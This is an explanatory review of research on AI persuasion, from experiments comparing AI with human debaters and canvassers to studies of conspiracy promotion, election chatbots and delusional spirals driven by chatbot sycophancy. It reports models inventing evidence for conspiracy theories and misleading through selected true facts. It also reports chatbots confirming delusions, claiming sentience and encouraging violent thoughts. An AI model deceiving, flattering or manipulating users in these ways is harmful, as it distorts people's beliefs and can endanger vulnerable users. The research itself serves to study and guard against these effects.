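The debaters included four world champions. Their coaching tool let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasion could be due to chance. The most persuasive of all the human persuaders, a coached debater, had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI's average.

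### An AI held to human speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

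This comparison comes closer than the earlier ones to separating the effect of the material from the effect of the exchange. Conversations lasted about six and a half turns with or without the length limit, so the AI had as many chances to answer objections, but with the limit its replies were about a fifth as long. It kept about 70% of its persuasive effect. So most of the AI's effect in dialogue doesn't require long messages, though its advantage over experts seems to.

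The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The limit also made the AI seem more human, which may have affected how people responded.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it can make. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the limited AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The limit also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of their own learning by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in enjoyment.

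Each extra claim seems to have added less than the one before. Removing two thirds of the claims reduced the effect by only 30%. The effect fell by 4.2 points, whereas it would have fallen by 7.5 at the rate of 0.30 points per claim from the 2025 study of British adults. If the fall was due only to the removed claims, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points.

A receiver who responds only to the best argument she hears would show roughly this pattern. Suppose that the strength of arguments varies at random, with many weak ones and few strong ones (an exponential distribution). The expected strength of the best of n arguments is then proportional to

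1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is 3.1 for 12 arguments and 4.2 for 37. Such a receiver would keep 74% of the effect under the limit, close to the actual 70%. A receiver who added up equally strong claims would keep only about a third. However, an AI with room for 12 claims may choose its best 12, and this could make a receiver who adds them up look like one who picks out the best.

The coached debaters' results are hard to explain by the number of claims alone. They made 54% more claims, an increase of 1.6, which took them from about 3 per conversation to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made more than twice as many as that and was no more persuasive. If each doubling added 2.6 points, the AI should have been ahead by more than 3 points, which the interval rules out. The debaters were more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they had chosen topics that suited them or explained their points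 better.

Confident language does not explain the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. The AI used fewer words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, but it was still more persuasive. Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's success in the quiz partly to such words.

Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

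### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is well established, but the three-to-one ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

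The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, with the largest difference for help in turning an intention into a plan. UBC's interview about a study of GPT-4, *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), describes similar practical help. GPT-4 could recommend particular vegan brands or universities, whereas human persuaders were better at asking questions. Such help may matter more for actions than for opinions.

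In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

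### One AI on both sides of a conspiracy theory

The policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion on them need not be a mistake. Conspiracy theories offer a better test. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, and belief fell by about 20%. We would expect this result if people respond sensibly to good evidence, but also if they believe whatever a fluent AI argues.

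To distinguish these possibilities, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, randomly assigned 3,996 Americans to a model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Each participant had named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
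|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

All of these models except the one in the third row were allowed to invent evidence. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 alongside the last three models in the table. It mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points even when GPT-5.2 was instructed to raise it.

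The first two models had about the same average effect whether they argued for or against a participant's theory, but the distributions differed. With the first model, 16% of participants who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the truth may therefore produce large changes of mind somewhat more often.

Arguing against the theory had a clearer advantage over arguing for it when researchers measured what people would share publicly, rather than what they believed. In the experiment with the four newest models, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the percentage of participants who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 points. When the AI argued for the theory, that percentage rose by less than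 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to have been more careful about what they would tell others than about what they believed.

### What the average-belief rule implies

By the corollary of the average-belief rule, a Bayesian who understands the sender does not, on average, come to believe a false claim more strongly. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the participants' theories as false. Even if all the others were true and the AI had raised belief in them from 55, the average starting point, to 100, the overall average would have risen by only about 4 points. The first model raised it by 13.6.

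The comparison doesn't depend on the fact-check. Random assignment gave both versions of the AI similar theories to argue about, and the corollary also rules out an average fall in belief in a true theory. Bayesian receivers who understand the sender therefore can't show large average changes in both directions, apart from complications like the identical twin who shares the defendant's DNA.

A mistaken starting belief about the theory cannot explain this result by itself, because for a simple true-or-false claim the corollary holds for any starting belief. The remaining explanations are that participants were mistaken about the AI or that they weighed what it said incorrectly. The result does not show which, because both mistakes can produce the same numbers.

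Suppose a perfect Bayesian starts out 55% confident in the theory and is wrong only about the AI's instructions. She thinks there is a 26% chance that it argues for whichever side is true, and a 74% chance that it argues for a side chosen by a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to 68% if she hears it argue for the theory and falls to 42% if she hears it argue against. The actual averages with the first model were about 69 and 43.

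Another woman might know that the AI is arguing an assigned side but take its facts as an impartial sample, like the judge who didn't know that the prosecutor had picked three witnesses out of ten. If she hears 13 facts, roughly the number of substantive claims in these conversations, and thinks that each favours the AI's side by 1.045 to 1, her belief moves to 68% or 41%, depending on which side the AI argues. Telling both women about the AI's instructions would change only the Bayesian's response, because the other woman already knew about them.

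Costello and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. But nobody told them until after the conversation that the AI had instructions to argue one side or permission to invent evidence.

Differences between participants are consistent with people being mistaken about the AI. The perfect Bayesian in the example changes her beliefs more, in either direction, if she thinks the AI is more likely to be honest. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more readily in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. But people who trust AI may also check its claims less carefully, which would have the same effect.

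### Voters who knew what the AI wanted

In experiments on elections, researchers come closer to telling people about the sender's instructions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than television-style video advertisements typically do. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris bots moved Trump voters towards Harris. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the paper.

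According to Nature Asia (2025), these participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they changed their views anyway. So an AI can persuade people even when they know its motive. But the voters still didn't know how many unfavourable facts the AI had left out, which an informed receiver would need to know.

Facts about policy persuaded voters more than talk about the candidates' personalities, as Nature Asia also reports. In all three countries, the models that supported the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

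The voters may have been rational. Harris and Trump voters might each have started with too low an opinion of the other candidate's policies. Accurate information would then move them towards that candidate, even if they weighed it perfectly. This doesn't explain the conspiracy experiment, where the same kinds of participants moved in opposite directions on the same kinds of claims.

### Instructions to be truthful

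In Costello and colleagues' third experiment, standard GPT-4o had to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its relevant claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against a theory hardly changed.

Part of the reduction came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 points of the reduction, and not following instructions for about 3.

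The AI still raised belief in mostly false theories with mostly true statements, by selecting facts and leaving out their context. In the fourth experiment, when the models promoted theories, the fact-check rated 89% of Gemini's relevant claims and 41% of Claude's as false, yet Claude raised belief more. Lying evidently isn't the main source of this kind of persuasion, and a filter that catches only false statements would miss much of it.

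### Corrections

After the AI promoted a theory to participants, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, average belief in the theory fell from about 69 to 49, which was 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

The correction combined a disclosure about the sender with rebuttals that gave participants new evidence about the theory. If participants had merely misjudged the AI, the disclosure alone should have returned their belief to about 55, and only the rebuttals should have lowered it further. Costello and colleagues measured belief only after both steps, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

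Some of the effect of hearing the case for their theory may also have remained after the correction. People who had heard only the case against their theory ended at about 43, 6 points lower than people who had heard the case for it and then the correction. But the two groups had different conversations. The correction also came immediately, from an AI that had the whole transcript, and people who use a misleading chatbot elsewhere will seldom get one that fast or that specific.

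### Arguing back

People also produce their own arguments in a dialogue, and they seem to produce fewer when they think they are talking to an AI system. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, an LLM wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view.

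People who believed they were talking to an AI system argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade the AI, and that not defending their own view made them more open to the AI's.

Only the label differed, so it must have caused both changes, but whether the first change caused the second is less certain. The label might separately have made people less argumentative and more trusting, perhaps because they thought a chatbot would know more about exercise. An experiment that asked half the participants to write down objections would test this more directly. The topics were also matters of taste, which few people feel much need to defend.

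Other experiments suggest that the label matters less. In the quiz, 51% of people with a human partner wrongly believed they were talking to an AI system, and they complied about as often as those who guessed correctly. On Telegram, Havin and Kleinman's participants knew whether their partner was a person or a bot, and changed slightly fewer answers after talking with the bot. Neither comparison isolates the label's effect as well as Tomaino's, because people in the quiz formed their own beliefs about their partner, and the bots and people on Telegram wrote different things.

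The AI's speed may also discourage counter-arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, fast messages may have given people less chance to evaluate the claims. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so the AI's effect should then have faded faster than the human persuaders'. But 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of theirs. Both figures are close to zero, so this is weak evidence against the idea that speed discourages counter-arguments.

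In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with an LLM once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. Early in each conversation, the interface offered ready-made challenges, such as asking the model whether it was sure. Participants' convictions stayed largely stable, and those who trusted LLMs more reported more change. The study had no comparison group without these challenges, so they may not be why convictions stayed stable.

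### What each explanation means for a model of the receiver

The evidence so far suggests four reasons why an AI dialogue persuades: it supplies a lot of evidence, people argue back less, they trust the AI, and it tailors what it says to them. A simple model can represent all four:

new log odds = old log odds + t × S − c

Here S is the combined strength of the AI's arguments as the receiver sees them, t is how much she trusts the AI, and c is the strength of the counterarguments she thinks of during the conversation.

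If the volume of evidence matters most, S must grow with the number of claims, but by less with each additional claim. The receiver must also overlook how the AI selected the claims. The best support for this explanation comes from limiting the AI to human speed, because the researchers assigned the limit at random. If the explanation is right, a warning about the AI's motives would help the receiver only if she also learned what the AI had left out.

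Counter-arguments, c, matter only if the receiver has limited memory. They add nothing for a Bayesian, because her previous log odds already include everything she could say in reply. A receiver who has to recall her reasons one at a time is influenced by which ones come to mind during the conversation, so a sender gains by keeping her from thinking of objections. Asking her to list her objections first would protect her without giving her any new information.

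If trust is the explanation, the receiver may reason perfectly and be wrong only about t, which she can correct as she learns more. The quiz-takers who caught Claude out and then complied less behaved like this. The voters are harder to explain by trust alone, because they already knew the AI was partisan.

Tailoring increases S by choosing arguments that fit the receiver, so the model would need different types of receiver and a sender who learns which type he faces. The evidence for tailoring is the weakest. Personal information added less than half a point in the 2025 study of British adults. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts. But the AI could read the participant's replies in all of these dialogues, so they do not show how much it gains from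 responding to them.

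## Long conversations outside experiments

The conversations in the experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk with a chatbot daily for weeks or months, and a few become convinced of things that are plainly false. Researchers can't ethically try to produce such convictions in volunteers, so the evidence comes from people who report harm, logs of their conversations, and mathematical models. In most of these cases the chatbot kept agreeing with the user, a behavior called sycophancy, and nobody seems to have been trying to persuade her of anything.

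### Who counted the cases

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) retells both cases from press reports. Journalists call such episodes "AI psychosis" or "delusional spirals".

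The most quoted count comes from the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support group for people who say that chatbots have harmed them. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of almost 300 cases and say reporters have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. In March 2026 the group's founder, Etienne Brisson, told Futurism the figure was 350. These figures count cases that people submitted, not diagnoses, and depend partly on how many people have heard of the group.

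Olsen and others searched psychiatrists' case notes and found a smaller number, 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Neither count can be turned into a rate without knowing how many people used chatbots just as heavily and were fine.

### Nineteen chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) provide the closest look at these conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the logs of 19 people, one of whom died by suicide. Some logs came through a public survey about chatbots and harm, and others through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. By comparison, the persuasive dialogues in the large British experiment averaged seven turns.

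Moore and colleagues drew up a list of 28 behaviours and had one of Google's Gemini models mark where each occurred. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's marks matched the majority view of three human raters 78% of the time. The main findings were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
- The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages.
- The chatbot gave the user or the conversation grand significance in 37.5% of its messages, for example by telling someone that an idea would become "multibillion-dollar IP".
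- After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 17% of cases according to one passage and in a third of cases according to others. The sycophancy category is also broad, since it includes summarising what the user just said to show understanding, which a polite assistant does with everybody.

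Self-selection limits the study more than these discrepancies do. The logs came only from people who blamed a chatbot for harm, or from their families, and only if they were willing to share private conversations. The researchers also left out logs that showed no delusions. The study therefore can't show how common such episodes are, or what these 19 people would have come to believe without a chatbot. It also can't show that sycophancy sets these conversations apart, because it has no logs from contented users, whom chatbots may flatter just as often. The link between romantic messages and conversation length doesn't establish that one causes the other, since people who are already absorbed may both stay longer and grow fonder of the chatbot.

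Interviews lend some support to the logs. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed people who reported losing touch with reality after heavy chatbot use. Moore and colleagues say they also interviewed many of their participants, and that these accounts agreed with the logs.

### Who influences whom

A person who already holds a delusion may bring it to the chatbot, much as earlier patients incorporated radio and television into theirs. If so, the chatbot's agreement would reflect her belief without affecting her. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to distinguish this from mutual influence, using the logs of the same 19 people. An LLM marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as appearing to endorse an impossible or highly implausible idea.

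They then modelled the log odds that the next message would endorse a delusion. In the model, each earlier delusional message shifts these odds, and the effect fades as the conversation goes on. The effect can run in four directions, and the table gives the strength of each in log odds.

| Direction of influence | Strength of one message | Turns until half of it has faded | Average push across the logs |
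|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply and almost none a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest average effect on its replies, 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of a delusional reply. Once the chatbot has endorsed an idea, it tends to keep endorsing it, even when the user's latest message doesn't.

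The model fits the data much better when it lets the chatbot influence the user. The chatbot's past messages therefore help to predict the user's next one, beyond what her own past messages predict, but this doesn't prove that they cause it. If a conversation turns to the user's theory of the universe and stays there for an hour, both sides will keep producing messages that count as delusional, and each side's messages will help to predict the other's. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes of this kind could mislead them. The LLM's labels are also noisy, since human raters agreed with only about two thirds of its flags on user messages, and the labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

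Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues could match to a model were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current models still show the behaviours typical of these episodes. Because each test begins partway through a real conversation, it measures whether a chatbot can pull back after the conversation has gone wrong, which a test with a fresh conversation can't measure. The test doesn't measure whether a better reply would have changed the user's mind.

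### A million and a half ordinary conversations

Estimating a rate requires conversations that were not selected for their outcomes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), they found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048% (about one in 2,100), they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it.

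In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude misled users more often by agreeing with what they already believed than by inventing facts. Sharma and colleagues describe groups of conversations in which Claude answered users' suspicions of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built further suspicions on each answer. Most of the groups they identified escalated this way, and the user was typically looking for confirmation.

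Sharma and colleagues regard the 0.048% as a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief often don't come back to mention it. The method also examines one conversation at a time, so a spiral that runs over many would be hard to see. But rating errors could also make the figure too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In the validation, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, which supports using the ratings for broad categories but doesn't rule out errors of that size.

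The rates are also per conversation and can't be turned into a share of users. A person with 250 conversations has many more chances to appear in the count than a person with two.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that trains its chatbot on these ratings will therefore tend to reward agreement.

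### A model of a bot that agrees

Chandra and colleagues ask whether agreement alone could produce a spiral in someone who reasons perfectly. Their user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In fact they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with probability 60% and otherwise says that they are safe.
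2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that the bot flatters in a given round instead of answering impartially. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and others that puts it at 50% to 70% for leading chatbots. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which they call a catastrophic spiral.

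The simulations cover two kinds of bot and two kinds of user. One bot may fabricate a supporting fact when it has none, and the other only chooses among true facts. The naive user thinks the bot is impartial. The informed user knows how the bot works but not how often it is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate during the conversation, initially treating every rate as equally likely.

| User | Bot that may fabricate | Bot that reports only true facts |
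|---|---|---|
| Naive | Spirals rise from almost none to 50% as the sycophancy rate goes from 0 to 100% | Fewer spirals, but clearly more than with an impartial bot even at a rate of 10% |
| Informed | Clearly more than with an impartial bot at rates of 10% to 50%, falling from 60% upwards | Clearly more than with an impartial bot at rates of 20% and above |

To check that flattery mattered, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that fabricates at random, regardless of what the user has said. The naive user spiralled less often with this bot than with the flatterer at every rate above zero. Random falsehoods push her both ways, while the flatterer's push her further in the direction she already leans.

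In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of naive users ended up deluded when the bot could make things up and flattered them 80% of the time.

### How true facts can feed a false belief

Chandra and colleagues show, only by simulation, that a bot which never lies can do this even though 60% of all the facts point to the truth. A short calculation, which uses their numbers but is not in their paper, shows how.

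A truthful bot that always flatters can support the naive user only if at least one of its two facts agrees with her. Both facts point to safety with probability (3/5)² = 36%, so when she says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can support her 64% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, it can support her 1 − (2/5)² = 84% of the time. If neither fact supports her, the bot has to report one against her.

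Let q be her belief that vaccines are dangerous, which is also the probability that she says so. The chance that the next fact she hears points to danger is then

0.64 × q + 0.16 × (1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This equals one half when q is 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. Each fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so on average her log odds drift towards the truth when q is below 71% and further towards the falsehood when q is above it.

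At her starting point of 50%, the formula gives 40%, the same as for an impartial bot, so the flatterer does no harm on average in the first round. If chance then moves her towards the truth, she learns it faster than she would from an impartial bot. The flatterer does harm when a few early facts happen to point the wrong way, because she then voices the false view more often and hears more in its favour.

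To become 99% sure of danger, she has to hear 12 more facts for danger than for safety, since 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial bot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. With the truthful flatterer, it is about 15%, and nearly all of that chance falls within the first 100 rounds. Once she reaches 99%, her chance of ever returning to the truth with this bot is only about 1 in 200.

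The tipping point depends on how often the bot flatters:

| Sycophancy rate | Tipping point if the bot may fabricate | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 57% | 85% |
| 30% | 73% | None |
| 10% | None | None |

With a truthful bot, belief in the falsehood can become self-sustaining only if the bot flatters in more than about 42% of rounds. With a fabricating bot, the threshold is about 17%. Below these rates, a spiral is still possible, but only after a run of bad luck. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a related threshold in a different mathematical model, in which sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial leaning once it passes a critical value, and only strong outside evidence can reverse it.

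The model's results also depend on how the user speaks. A user who always voices the view she finds likelier, instead of voicing each view in proportion to her belief, is more likely to spiral. With the truthful flatterer, her chance rises from 15% to just over 25%. The flatterer would have no view to agree with if she asked neutral questions and never revealed her own.

### The user who knows about sycophancy

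Chandra and colleagues emphasise that the informed user remains vulnerable. But there is a strict limit on how vulnerable she can be, because her beliefs are accurate on average.

Imagine a very large number of conversations. In half of them vaccines are dangerous, in half they are safe, and the sycophancy rate varies as she expects, with every rate equally common. Now collect all the conversations in which she at some point becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Because she reasons correctly about a bot she understands, she is right in at least 99 out of 100 of these. The conversations where she is right can make up at most half of the total, since vaccines are dangerous in only half. Those where she is wrong are therefore at most 1/99 of a half. Vaccines are safe in the other half, so when they are safe, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the opposite is at most

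(1/99 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/99, or about 1%

This holds for any number of rounds and for both kinds of bot. By the same arithmetic, the prosecutor could convict at most 3/7 of innocent defendants.

The bound is an average over sycophancy rates, so the risk can be higher at some rates if it is lower at others. The published curves are consistent with this. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds* notes that the vertical axis for informed users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. The "significantly higher" rates for informed users are therefore higher by at most about 1.5 percentage points, a difference that 10,000 simulations per setting are enough to detect. In Konigsberg's version, which measures belief only at the end of 50 rounds, fewer than 0.2% of informed users were deluded at any sycophancy rate.

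Knowing about sycophancy thus removes nearly all of the risk in this model. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters across a billion users, and 0.1% of a billion is indeed a million people. But across the same number of users, the benefit of informing them is far larger, since it lowers the risk at a high sycophancy rate from nearly one in two to around one in 100 or less.

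Surprisingly, an informed user is more likely to spiral with a truthful flatterer than with one that fabricates. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones. There may also be a simpler reason: a bot that often fabricates gives her so little real information that her confidence stays near 50%, whereas true facts can make her highly confident, usually of the right conclusion but occasionally of the wrong one.

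Konigsberg argues that vigilance protects an informed user but not the people around her. In his extension, the user talks to a friend after talking to the bot. He compares the friend's belief in the truth with that of someone whose informant learned the truth from an impartial bot. When the user's bot flatters 80% of the time, the friend's belief ends up 9.8 points lower if the user was naive and 9.4 points lower if she was informed. However, the informed user has learned little from a bot she couldn't trust, so she has little to pass on. Her friend mostly misses out on the truth, which is a real loss but a milder one than adopting a false belief.

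### What "even ideal Bayesians" means

An ideal Bayesian can still be wrong about where her evidence comes from. The naive user in the paper by Chandra and colleagues is wrong about the bot in this way, and all of the high spiral rates occur with her. The headline figure of 50% requires a bot that fabricates whenever that helps it to agree, and a user who never suspects the bot in 100 rounds. The paper's title has encouraged some strong readings. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, for example, describes an ideal Bayesian as someone who "by definition, should be immune to manipulation".

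The informed user is also right about the bot, so by the average-belief rule, her belief in the falsehood doesn't rise on average over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. A few informed users still end up badly wrong.

Chandra and colleagues call the ideal user an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This holds for accuracy, since nobody could make better use of what the bot reports, but other users could be less prone to spirals. A person who ignored the bot would stay at 50% and never spiral, and the judge in the theory of conservative receivers, who clung to her prior, would need more one-sided evidence than the ideal user to reach 99%.

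Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. A Bayesian who concluded that the bot had been inventing its support would discard that support and go most of the way back to her original belief. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. The model doesn't account for people wanting a belief to be true or having given up a good deal for it. It also leaves out the bot's memory. The model's bot responds only to the user's latest opinion, whereas in the 19 logs the chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going.

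The bot in the model also has no goal of persuading anyone. It supports whatever the user says, and it would lead her to the truth just as readily if her first few facts pointed that way. A sender who wanted her to think that vaccines are dangerous would report a fact that points to danger whenever he had one, whatever she said. He would have one 64% of the time, and a naive user who heard nothing else would become 99% sure of the danger within 100 rounds in about 97% of conversations, compared with 15% for the truthful flatterer. The spirals therefore show that a chatbot can lead people far astray without trying to persuade them, but they don't measure what a deliberate persuader could do.

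### Limits on deliberate persuasion

The persuader with a 97% success rate needs a user who will listen for 100 rounds, trusts it and hears from nobody else. Experiments meet some of these conditions by paying people to take part. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention and shifting a view they already hold are both harder than being persuasive.

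Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 with traditional campaign methods. An LLM can produce arguments for almost no money, so most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting people's attention, and AI does little to reduce that cost.

The effect shrinks further when few people are willing to talk. Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000 voters and 20 of them agree to a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot. If the chatbot moves those 20 by 10 points, roughly the average in the large British experiment, the 1,000 voters move by 0.2 points on average. If about 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in that experiment, the average falls to 0.08 points. The 20 who agree may also differ from people who sign up for paid studies, perhaps because they already like the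 candidate.

A static message has an advantage here because people can see or hear it without agreeing to take part. A video advertisement that moves viewers by one point and reaches 500 of the 1,000 people would have more than twice the chatbot's total effect.

These limits are weaker for a sender who already has an audience. The people in the 19 logs used the chatbot without a campaign to reach them, and they came back hundreds of times. A company that runs a popular chatbot could reach people in millions of ongoing conversations by changing the chatbot's instructions. Other senders can now buy space beside such conversations. PPC Land reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. But an advertisement next to a chat is still a static message as long as the advertiser cannot influence the chatbot's replies.

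Competing sources are the other main limit. In the sycophancy model, suppose the naive user also reads one impartially chosen fact after every round with the truthful flatterer. The belief above which she drifts further into the falsehood then rises from 71% to 92%. With two such facts per round, she drifts back towards the truth from every level of belief. If the bot always flatters and may fabricate, she would need five facts per round for the same result. Someone who, like Torres, has cut off his family and spends his days with the chatbot may see almost no such facts.
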